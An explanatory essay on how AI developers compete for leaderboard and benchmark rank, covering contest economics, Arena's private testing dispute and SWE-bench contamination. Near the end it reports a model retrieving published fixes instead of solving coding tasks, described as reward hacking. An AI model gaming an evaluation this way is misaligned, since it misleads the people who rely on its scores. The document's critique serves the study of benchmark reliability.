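# How AI developers compete for benchmark and leaderboard rank, and what the competition costs

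## Positional goods, contests and AI leaderboards

AI developers submit their models to public tests, and leaderboards rank the models by score. A high rank may bring customers, investors and recruits, so developers devote money, staff and computing power to improving their rank. But the number of high places is fixed, so one model can rise only if others fall. If every developer works twice as hard, the order can stay the same.

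Economists have studied competition for relative position for decades, in markets as different as housing and lobbying. Their tools can help estimate how much of AI developers' effort cancels out when all rivals match it, and whether that effort takes resources away from safety work. American colleges provide a longer record of competition for rank, since *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them in 1983. In both fields, competitors for rank are also competing commercially, and the commercial competition is larger. A developer that builds a better model usually climbs the leaderboard and also sells more, but many of its new customers would have come without a leaderboard. Most of the evidence doesn't separate the two kinds of competition, which limits what anyone can conclude about rank alone.

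### Fixed benchmarks and blind votes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace the practice to the 1960s, when two researchers at Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits by hand, then put the 1,800 characters onto punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies. The shared data soon proved useful for testing methods of reading hand-printed characters. One method's inventors had recorded 78.4% accuracy, but its accuracy on the Bell Labs set was 19.6%. By the 2000s the comparison had become an open competition, with Netflix offering a million dollars for the best film recommendation algorithm.

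Fixed benchmarks are cheap to run and anyone can rerun them, but their questions stay the same. Those questions leak into the text that developers train on, and a model can learn the quirks of a dataset without learning the skill behind it. Orr and Kang mention a common training dataset that contained examples from GLUE, a well-known test of language understanding. Developers can also inflate a score deliberately through benchmark-specific tuning, which is extra training that raises the score on one test without a matching gain in general ability.

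Arena, the best-known leaderboard for chatbots, instead ranks models by visitors' votes. A research group called LMSYS opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became a company, first under the name LMArena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types any prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, which stops people from voting for a brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't affect the rankings.

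Since visitors write their own prompts, Arena has no answer key to leak. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give this as a main reason for building it. But Arena measures what its visitors like, which may not be what is correct or useful. Developers also have plenty of room to act strategically, partly because Arena lets them test unreleased models under codenames and sells them evaluations.

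### What a gap in score means

Arena ranks AI models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, to millions of votes. The method gives each AI model one score, using the set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable. Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announced the change, explains that most AI models stay the same after release, so it makes more sense to use all the votes at once, regardless of order. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

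The scores themselves mean nothing in isolation. Only the gaps matter. On Arena's scale a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and the chance that model A beats model B in a single vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points in the table Arena (2026) published on November 22, which covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, put another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, joint eighteenth with 1,490. The 37-point gap gives the leader a 1/(1 + 10^(−37/400)) chance of being preferred, so visitors would choose it about 55% of the time and the joint-eighteenth model about 45%.

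The same calculation gives the leader a 51% chance against the model in second place, 7 points behind. Matches become lopsided only far down the list. The leader would beat Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, about 78% of the time. The gap between top models seems to have narrowed during 2026. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, March 2026) put the leader's win rate against the 20th model at 58%. In late November, the leader's rate against the 22nd was just under 56%.

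Gaps this small are hard to distinguish from sampling error. The seventh and tenth models were 2 points apart. IT之家 lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 plus or minus 10, based on only 4,262 votes. Arena gives each model a unique rank but also shows a "rank spread", the best and worst places that the margins of error allow. Using IT之家's margins, Gemini 4 Carbon's spread could have been from first to about third.

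A model's rank also depends on whose votes are counted. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models to fit separate rankings for different languages. Grok-4, which was in the top five overall, came 52nd in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A single global ranking therefore hides disagreement among users, and a developer might climb it by pleasing the largest group of voters. The paper also puts the chance of winning with a 50-point lead at 0.53; the rating formula gives 0.57, which is still close to a coin toss.

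### Rank as a positional good

A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how it ranks against what others have. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His best-known line, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," is an epigraph in Xiao (2024).

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, did most to develop the idea. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) presents two choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. The second is between four weeks of vacation a year when others get six and two weeks when others get one. Here most people say they would take the four weeks, even though others get more. Housing is positional, and vacation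 time is much less so.

Frank's argument depends on the difference between the two answers. If people cared about rank equally in everything, they would have no reason to shift money from one thing to another. Because they care about it more in housing, each household gives up some leisure to buy a bigger house. Others do the same, so relative positions don't change, and everyone ends up with too much house and too little leisure. Frank compares this to an arms race, in which two countries cut domestic consumption to buy weapons and neither becomes safer. He had formally proved the result in 1985.

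A positional externality is the loss that one competitor's rise imposes on those it passes. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, gives the example of job candidates whose expensive suits make everyone else's look worse. Leaderboards provide cleaner examples. In the week to November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered Arena's table in third place and moved Meta's Muse Wonder from third to fourth. Meta's model had not become worse, so its users lost nothing, and any loss fell on Meta.

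That "if" is important because rank is an *indirect* positional good for developers. They want it for what it may bring, while a homeowner may enjoy having the biggest house on the street for its own sake. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat leaderboards like Arena as credible signals of a model's quality, and presumably some researchers use them to choose employers. This fits Frank's theory that positional arms races come less from envy than from the practical rewards of relative position. For example, a family that falls behind its neighbors' spending on housing may have to send its children to a worse school. But an indirect good is worth only as much as the rewards it brings. If buyers stopped looking at Arena, first place there would be worth very little, though improvements to the model itself would still be valuable.

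In a winner-take-all market, small differences in performance bring large differences in reward. Sherwin Rosen explained why in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Buyers would rather hear one outstanding singer than several mediocre ones, and recordings let that singer serve the whole market at little extra cost, so someone slightly better than the rest can earn many times more. Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that such markets had spread well beyond entertainment and that they attract too many contestants, who spend too much trying to win.

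AI models fit the description only in part. One model can serve millions of people, but each answer uses computing power, and buyers care about the price. Arena's table recommends MiMo-V2.6-Pro for "near-frontier performance" at a tenth of the price. With 1,481 points, it would lose to the leader about 57% of the time, which many buyers could accept. The mathematical model in Hays and colleagues reflects some of this. They assume, without having measured it, that a developer gains from first place on a list and gets nothing for second. But they allow for many separate lists, such as the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) or the best model below a certain price. They chose this setup because developers regularly submit models that have no chance of finishing first overall.

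Even steep rewards may reflect real value. Frank compared would-be hedge fund managers to newcomers in a crowded gold field, who mostly find gold that someone else would have found anyway. A 2007 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied with Frank's own observation that a slightly better manager can add hundreds of millions of dollars to a large organization's profits. If so, it is sensible to pay a lot for small differences. The same could hold for a model that is slightly better at a task that millions of people need done, though it's harder to believe of a 7-point lead on Arena.

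### How much rivals spend

Economists call a competition a contest when everyone pays for their effort and only the best placed get a reward. Gordon Tullock, who studied lobbying, published the standard model in 1980. Suppose n rivals compete for one prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one rival spends x and all the others together spend Y, then

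expected profit = V · x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². It pays to keep spending until the next dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected prize:

V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1

If the rivals are all alike they all spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Putting these into the equation gives

V · (n − 1)x/(n²x²) = 1, and therefore x = (n − 1)V/n²

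This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. The following example shows the equilibrium for a prize of 100.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each | Expected profit of each if all halve their spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 5.5 |

As more rivals join, each spends less, but their total spending rises as a share of the prize. Five developers competing for a prize worth 100 spend a total of 80.

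The last column shows why people call this kind of spending wasteful. If two rivals each cut their spending from 25 to 12.5, each saves 12.5 but still accounts for half the total and wins half the time. The same is true for any number of rivals and any starting amounts, because halving everyone's spending leaves each rival's share unchanged.

Each competitor would like the other to hold back, but neither wants to do so alone. If one spends only 12.5, the other's best reply is to spend about 22.9, which gives it a 65% chance of winning and raises its expected profit from 37.5 to 41.8. The competitor that held back then has an expected profit of 22.9, less than the 25 it made when both spent freely.

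Tullock's contest works like a lottery, in which spending more improves the odds of winning but never guarantees it. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder is certain to win, which makes the competition fiercer. With two rivals and a prize of 100, no fixed pair of bids is stable. If you bid 40, I should bid 41, you should then bid 42, and so on until outbidding the other would take more than the prize is worth. One of us should then drop to zero, and the bids start climbing again. The only equilibrium has each rival choosing at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A bid of 30 against such an opponent wins 30% of the time, for an expected prize of 30. Every other bid in that range also breaks even on average, so neither rival expects a profit. Total spending averages 100, the full value of the prize, compared with 50 in the lottery.

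Restraint is also harder to sustain than in the lottery. If both rivals agreed to keep their random bids between 0 and 50, each would make 25 on average. But either one could break the agreement, bid just over 50, win for certain and make almost 50. Cheating would nearly double its profit, compared with a gain of about a ninth in the lottery.

Whether Arena is closer to the lottery or the auction depends on how much luck affects the ranking. If visitors directly compared two AI models 1,000 times, and the true gap between them was 7 points, the distance between first and second in November, the better one would have about a 75% chance of winning most of the votes. With a gap of 37 points, its chance would be more than 99%. The votes therefore behave like a lottery between close rivals and like an auction on quality when the gap is larger. Quality is also uncertain, since an expensive training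 run can produce a disappointing model. On balance, the lottery looks like the better guide to the top of the table, though neither contest model is based on data about what developers spend.

### Which spending cancels out

In both models the prize is fixed and the spending produces nothing except a chance of winning it. Real spending usually produces something else as well, so it cancels out only if two conditions hold. When all rivals match the spending, their order stays the same and nobody outside the contest is better off.

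Submitting copies of the same model is close to a pure case of positional competition. If a developer submits a model to Arena twice, each copy collects its own votes, so their scores can differ by chance, and the developer can cite whichever copy ranks higher. Hays and colleagues prove that this can benefit the developer under Arena's current method, even when voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If every developer did it, comparable rivals would gain no advantage over one another, users would get no new models, and many votes would go to comparisons between identical models.

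If every developer makes its model better at mathematics, the order may again stay the same, but students and engineers will have better tools, so the spending fails the second part of the test. An unchanged leaderboard is therefore not evidence of waste. Benchmark-specific tuning is wasteful by definition, but most projects combine it with useful improvements, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of a higher score comes from each.

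McClure and Lee (2024) make a version of this point against Frank in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*. They follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities. Spending that looks like mere display today may be paying for the early, expensive versions of something everyone will use later. The argument applies easily to AI, where abilities that only the top-ranked models had in one year often appear in cheap models the next. However, it doesn't justify submitting duplicate entries to leaderboards.

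Kashdan and Klein (2006) make the broadest criticism of Frank in *Assume the Positional*. They accept that positional goods are scarce, but argue that various mechanisms already reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action, particularly consumption taxes. They think his argument rests on several shaky assumptions, including that winner-take-all markets are widespread, that people fail to find voluntary ways of dealing with the harm, and that leisure and government activities are much less positional than the things he wants to tax.

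Frank replied in *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously*, first addressing his two critics' complaint that he lacked "libertarian sensibilities". In another paper, *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, he answered that kind of objection on its own terms by applying John Stuart Mill's rule that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Frank argues that many positional externalities count as harm under this rule because they impose large economic costs, beyond any hurt feelings, on people who cannot easily avoid them.

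The evidence on leisure favors Frank. A survey of a random sample of Swedes, published in 2007 by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, found that people judged income and cars largely by comparison with others', and leisure and car safety much less so. This summary comes from *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, whose writer had complained earlier that day that Frank's book *Luxury Fever* offered no such evidence. By analogy, AI developers would overspend on whatever leaderboards show and underspend on what buyers cannot compare, which might include safety.

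The other two doubts still matter for AI. If first place brings little more than fifth, the prize in Tullock's formula is small and so is the waste. And if developers or the people who run leaderboards can fix the problem themselves, governments have less reason to step in. Agreement would be easiest among equals, as in the table above, where everyone gains from halving, but real rivals are unequal. In *Cardinal Sins?*, a theoretical paper on spending for status, the level of spending that is best for society as a whole can leave the rich worse off than they were without a limit, much as a factory loses when it has to stop polluting a river. A developer in first place could likewise lose from a limit that would benefit the field as a whole, and might refuse it.

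## Meta's Llama 4 and private testing on Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models. One of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Arena with 1,417 points. Users were confused, because Maverick didn't seem better than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, gives the likely reason. Meta had entered an experimental version "optimized for conversationality" but released a different one to the public. When the released version appeared on Arena, it ranked much lower.

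Arena responded that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and it tightened its rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score published before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit".

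Entering one model and releasing another is easy to condemn, because the rank then doesn't reflect the model users get. Meta also tested dozens of versions privately on Arena in the weeks before the launch, which is harder to judge.

### The 27 private variants

A private variant is a model version that a developer tests on a leaderboard without listing it publicly. LMSYS (2024) described the original procedure in March 2024. Arena showed the unreleased model to visitors under an anonymous label until its rating settled or the developer withdrew it. Arena then privately sent the developer the rating and a sample of the votes.

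*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how developers used this option. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller AI developer with its own models on Arena. They combined records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the team also collected about 5,800 match-ups from the website and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Another 16 Meta variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43.

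Models sometimes misidentify who made them, so a few of these attributions may be wrong. The team collected match-ups only from January to March 2025, just before Llama 4 came out, so it may have missed equally heavy testing by other developers before their own launches. The public rankings provide some evidence of such testing. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it with another model a day later. Singh and colleagues think Google could hardly have done that without testing several variants at once.

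"The Leaderboard Illusion" also accused Arena of favoritism, because it found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. Arena replied that its policy had been public for over a year and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But at least four of Cohere's were experiments for the study, and Cohere had never tested privately before. Arena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy was unclear about this. Some developers probably didn't know about private testing, even if it was open to all of them.

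### Luck and real differences

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that all have a true score of 1,400, and Arena measures each one with a standard error of 10 points. That is roughly the precision that 1,200 votes give when models are closely matched. By chance, the highest of the 27 measured scores will be about 1,420 on average, which is 2 standard errors above the true score. A rival that tests one equally good model will average 1,400. The 20-point difference is more than half the gap between first place and joint eighteenth in Arena's November 2026 table.

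If every developer tests 27 variants, each gains the same 20 points on average, so none gets ahead. Each still pays for its testing, which takes about 32,000 votes from Arena's visitors. Taking the best of 27 does reduce the typical error in the top scores from 10 points to 5, but using the same votes on a single model would have reduced it to less than 2.

In practice, variants are rarely equally good. Developers often finish training with several candidates that are strong at different tasks, and they can use private testing to find out which one people prefer. The next table keeps the standard error at 10 points and varies the size of the true differences among the 27 variants.

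| Standard deviation of true scores | Best variant's measured lead over the average | Real part of the lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

As new votes come in, the part of the winner's lead that came from luck shrinks, leaving the part that reflects a real advantage. If the votes used to pick the winner eventually make up a tenth of its total, a 20-point lead due to luck shrinks to 2. By then, the developer may already have announced the model's launch-day rank.

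Much of the argument between Arena and its critics comes from mixing these two parts. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported large gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation they had assumed. In Arena's own simulation, which was based on real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that makes the same case as Arena's reply, adds that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

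Arena's figure is more believable if the gain comes from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 13 points too high. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. Still, 11 points exceeds the 7-point gap between first and second in November 2026. At the time of the dispute, Arena published scores after 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing, so the bias at launch could have been larger than its simulation implied.

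Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, around 20 points either way, overlapped. That's right, but a developer can still publish the higher-scoring copy and advertise its rank. With only two copies and margins that wide, the average gain from doing so is about 6 points.

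The team then compared two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is probably too big to be due to luck alone, so private testing would have helped Cohere find the version that Arena's visitors preferred.

Whether such a choice helps other users depends on how well Arena's visitors represent them. The visitors probably did prefer the experimental Maverick, since the released version ranked much lower. Meta's advantage was therefore at least partly real, but it was an advantage on Arena, for a model that the public didn't get.

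Arena first responded to the study by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. This disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, because a developer could still test dozens of models, publish the best score and leave the rest hidden. A score of 1,420 means something different on a developer's first attempt than on its twenty-seventh, and Willison pointed out that the hidden scores would help outsiders see how well developers were doing.

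### Votes as training data

Private variants give developers data as well as scores. A developer that runs its own model for Arena can see every prompt sent to it, so it learns more about what Arena's visitors ask when its models appear more often. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of match-ups, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup. Singh and colleagues estimated that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and that 41 fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, together received 8.9%.

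Arena disputed the last number, saying that open models made up 40.9% of the total once open-weight models such as Llama were included. The study's two categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the dispute is mainly about which models count as "open". Arena said it samples models unequally because showing the best ones more often, whoever makes them, gives visitors a better experience. That seems reasonable for visitors, but it also gives the leading developers more data, which can help them stay ahead.

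To measure how much training on the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in their mix of training data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with another AI model as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
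|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the 112% gain in the study's summary), while general knowledge fell slightly. Benchmark-specific tuning would produce the same pattern. Such tuning could work on a live leaderboard partly because some prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

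Arena responded that the experiment shows nothing about scores on Arena itself because ArenaHard involves no human votes. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6% with Arena's rankings. That correlation applies to ordinary models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment shows that the data helps a model answer Arena-style questions, but not how many points it would add when people vote.

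The study's last criticism was about how Arena retired models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing, including 89% of the open-source models and 80% of the proprietary ones. Bradley-Terry scores can estimate how two models compare without a direct matchup, but only if conditions stay similar. If Arena retires a model that is strong in Russian while most visitors write in English, the model's score cannot rise when more of them start writing in Russian. Arena agreed to mark retired models and now keeps a public list of them.

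### Public copies and a self-ranking rule

A ban on private testing would not end the advantage of extra attempts, because developers could still openly submit several copies of a model. Hays and colleagues call each copy's extra random draw a "lottery ticket". If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one developer submits five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. If all ten submit five copies, each developer's chance returns to 10%, but the leaderboard now has 50 entries and 1,225 possible pairs instead of 45. With the same total number of votes, each pair gets about 1/27 as many on average.

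To estimate how much adding copies of a model would help on the real leaderboards, the researchers took Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as each model's true quality, added one to five copies of one model at a time, and generated artificial votes. On the specialized lists for coding, expert questions and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single copy could lift some models by about eight places. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. They also mostly disappeared for the best and worst models, whose scores are farther apart. Copying therefore seems most useful in the middle of a list, or on a small list that a developer could hope to win.

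Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank to remove the incentive. Each developer must rank its own models in advance, and no model can receive a higher final score than any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1,500 and B scores 1,510, the rule lowers B to 1,500. If A scores 1,510 and B scores 1,500, both scores stand. Either way, the developer's best score is A's score, so adding B gains it nothing, even if Arena doesn't know that the two are copies.

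In the simulations, this cut the average gain from copying to about zero, though a few models could still rise about two places. It also brought the rankings closer to the true order, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

The rule has weaknesses. A developer with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one might rank the weaker model first, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the other's place on the open-weight list. Because models arrive over time, a developer could also submit a copy, check its score, then enter a new copy and rank it above the last one, repeating this until one gets a lucky score. The paper leaves that problem to future work. It doesn't object to private testing, which could help developers rank their own models correctly, provided Arena uses only fresh votes for the public score.

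### The winner's curse

The top model's score can overstate its ability even if every developer submits only one model and tests nothing in private. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The model in first place on a benchmark is probably good, but its score probably also benefited from luck in which questions were asked.

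In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 14 fixed benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again, and checked how far the winner's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on the full one. They then scaled the difference to the benchmark's full size. The leaders' scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than 1 point on half the benchmarks. As a check, they ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it.

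Errors of this size matter because leads are so small. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 models in a leading group whose order cannot be determined from the tasks.

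Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't reduce the luck in its scores, because the luck comes from having a limited number of questions. Adding questions does reduce it, but halving the error takes about four times as many. Some of the records that developers compete to set are therefore partly luck, and a developer that spends heavily to gain half a point may not have a better model than the developer it overtakes. The study doesn't cover Arena, where new votes keep arriving and gradually correct a lucky start.

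### Arena's current rules and its customers

Arena still lets developers privately test multiple variants of a model before launch, as Meta did with Llama 4, though it now forbids what Meta did at the launch itself. The number of variants is "subject to our system's constraints", with no fixed limit. Each variant stays up until it has enough votes, at least 1,000 and usually more, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena sends the results to the developer privately and shares conversation data to help it improve the model. For public models, however, the developer can't stop testing once it begins, and Arena publishes the score.

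Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena has done neither, but it marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. The new votes reduce much of the effect of luck on the score, although the policy doesn't require Arena to discard the earlier votes. Arena still doesn't disclose how many variants a developer tested.

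Arena has also changed its rules on sampling. The April 30, 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* listed increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of a permitted adjustment. The current version drops the example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

Arena's income comes from the companies it ranks and other businesses. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and business customers in September 2025. Sales were running at $30 million a year by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this isn't guaranteed recurring income. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the October round valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

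*Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, by the investment research firm Sacra, warns that Arena's business works only if people believe nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. But when developers pay by use, Arena probably earns more if they test more, which gives it a financial reason not to limit how many model variants they test.

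The $100 million is also a rough upper limit on what developers pay Arena to improve their rank. The true figure must be lower, since the total includes other businesses' spending and evaluations that developers buy to improve their products. Developers probably spend more on the staff time and computing power needed to make the variants, but they don't publish those figures.

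## SWE-bench Verified and training for the test

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 real software problems. Someone reported each problem as an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a programmer later fixed it. An AI model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

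OpenAI selected the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench, which contained vague tasks and tests that rejected correct answers. Software engineers checked 1,699 tasks, with three assigned to each. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted a reliable measure partly for safety, because a model's ability to do software work without human help counted towards its risk rating. But developers also used the benchmark to compare themselves with rivals, and scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models.

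By early 2026 the top models scored within a few points of each other, according to *DeepSWE and the End of Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an article about coding agents. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting scores

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) blames flawed tests and contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data.

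Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test requires a function named "get_annotation", a name the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that failed all of them would score at most 84%, only 3 points above the record.

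OpenAI looked for contamination by using one of its models to question three others about every task: a version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Contamination can help a model most where a test is unfair. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

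OpenAI competes on these scores, so it had a stake in the decision to drop the benchmark, but independent evidence supports the decision. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing what the programs did. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, so the drop probably didn't occur just because the disguise made the work harder. Three of the four models were small or cheap, so the effect on the strongest models may differ.

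Many tests were also too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter ones, which cut the scores of the top five coding agents by an average of 14.56 points. All of the top 30 changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but problems with it emerged faster. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The software company Hyrax (2026) dates this second audit to July 8, less than five months after the recommendation. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus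 4.8 retrieved the published fix instead of working one out in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved.

### Contamination and tuning

Contamination can happen by accident, because popular open-source code is in almost every developer's training data. A developer can also tune a model for a benchmark without the real questions, by writing thousands of similar practice tasks or training the model to use the format that a grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls contamination "benchleaking" and tuning "benchmaxxing", and looks for evidence of both.

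To detect contamination, the researchers gave four base models (models that have had only their initial training) a benchmark question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, an older coding test, including a typo. The researchers then rescored each model on 20 benchmarks, counting as wrong every question it had reproduced.

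| Base model | Average score | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first to last, but the correction is harsh. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, although the model could presumably have solved many of those problems without having seen them. Its true average probably lies between the two columns, so it may not belong in last place. The results don't show whether Baidu included the tests on purpose, but contamination is avoidable, since DeepSeek's model reproduced only 9% of HumanEval.

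The evidence of tuning comes from tests of finished models. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, was released in July 2026 as a contamination-free successor to SWE-bench Verified. When researchers slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of its tasks, the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changed tasks may be harder than the originals, and this comparison has no control like the one in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*.

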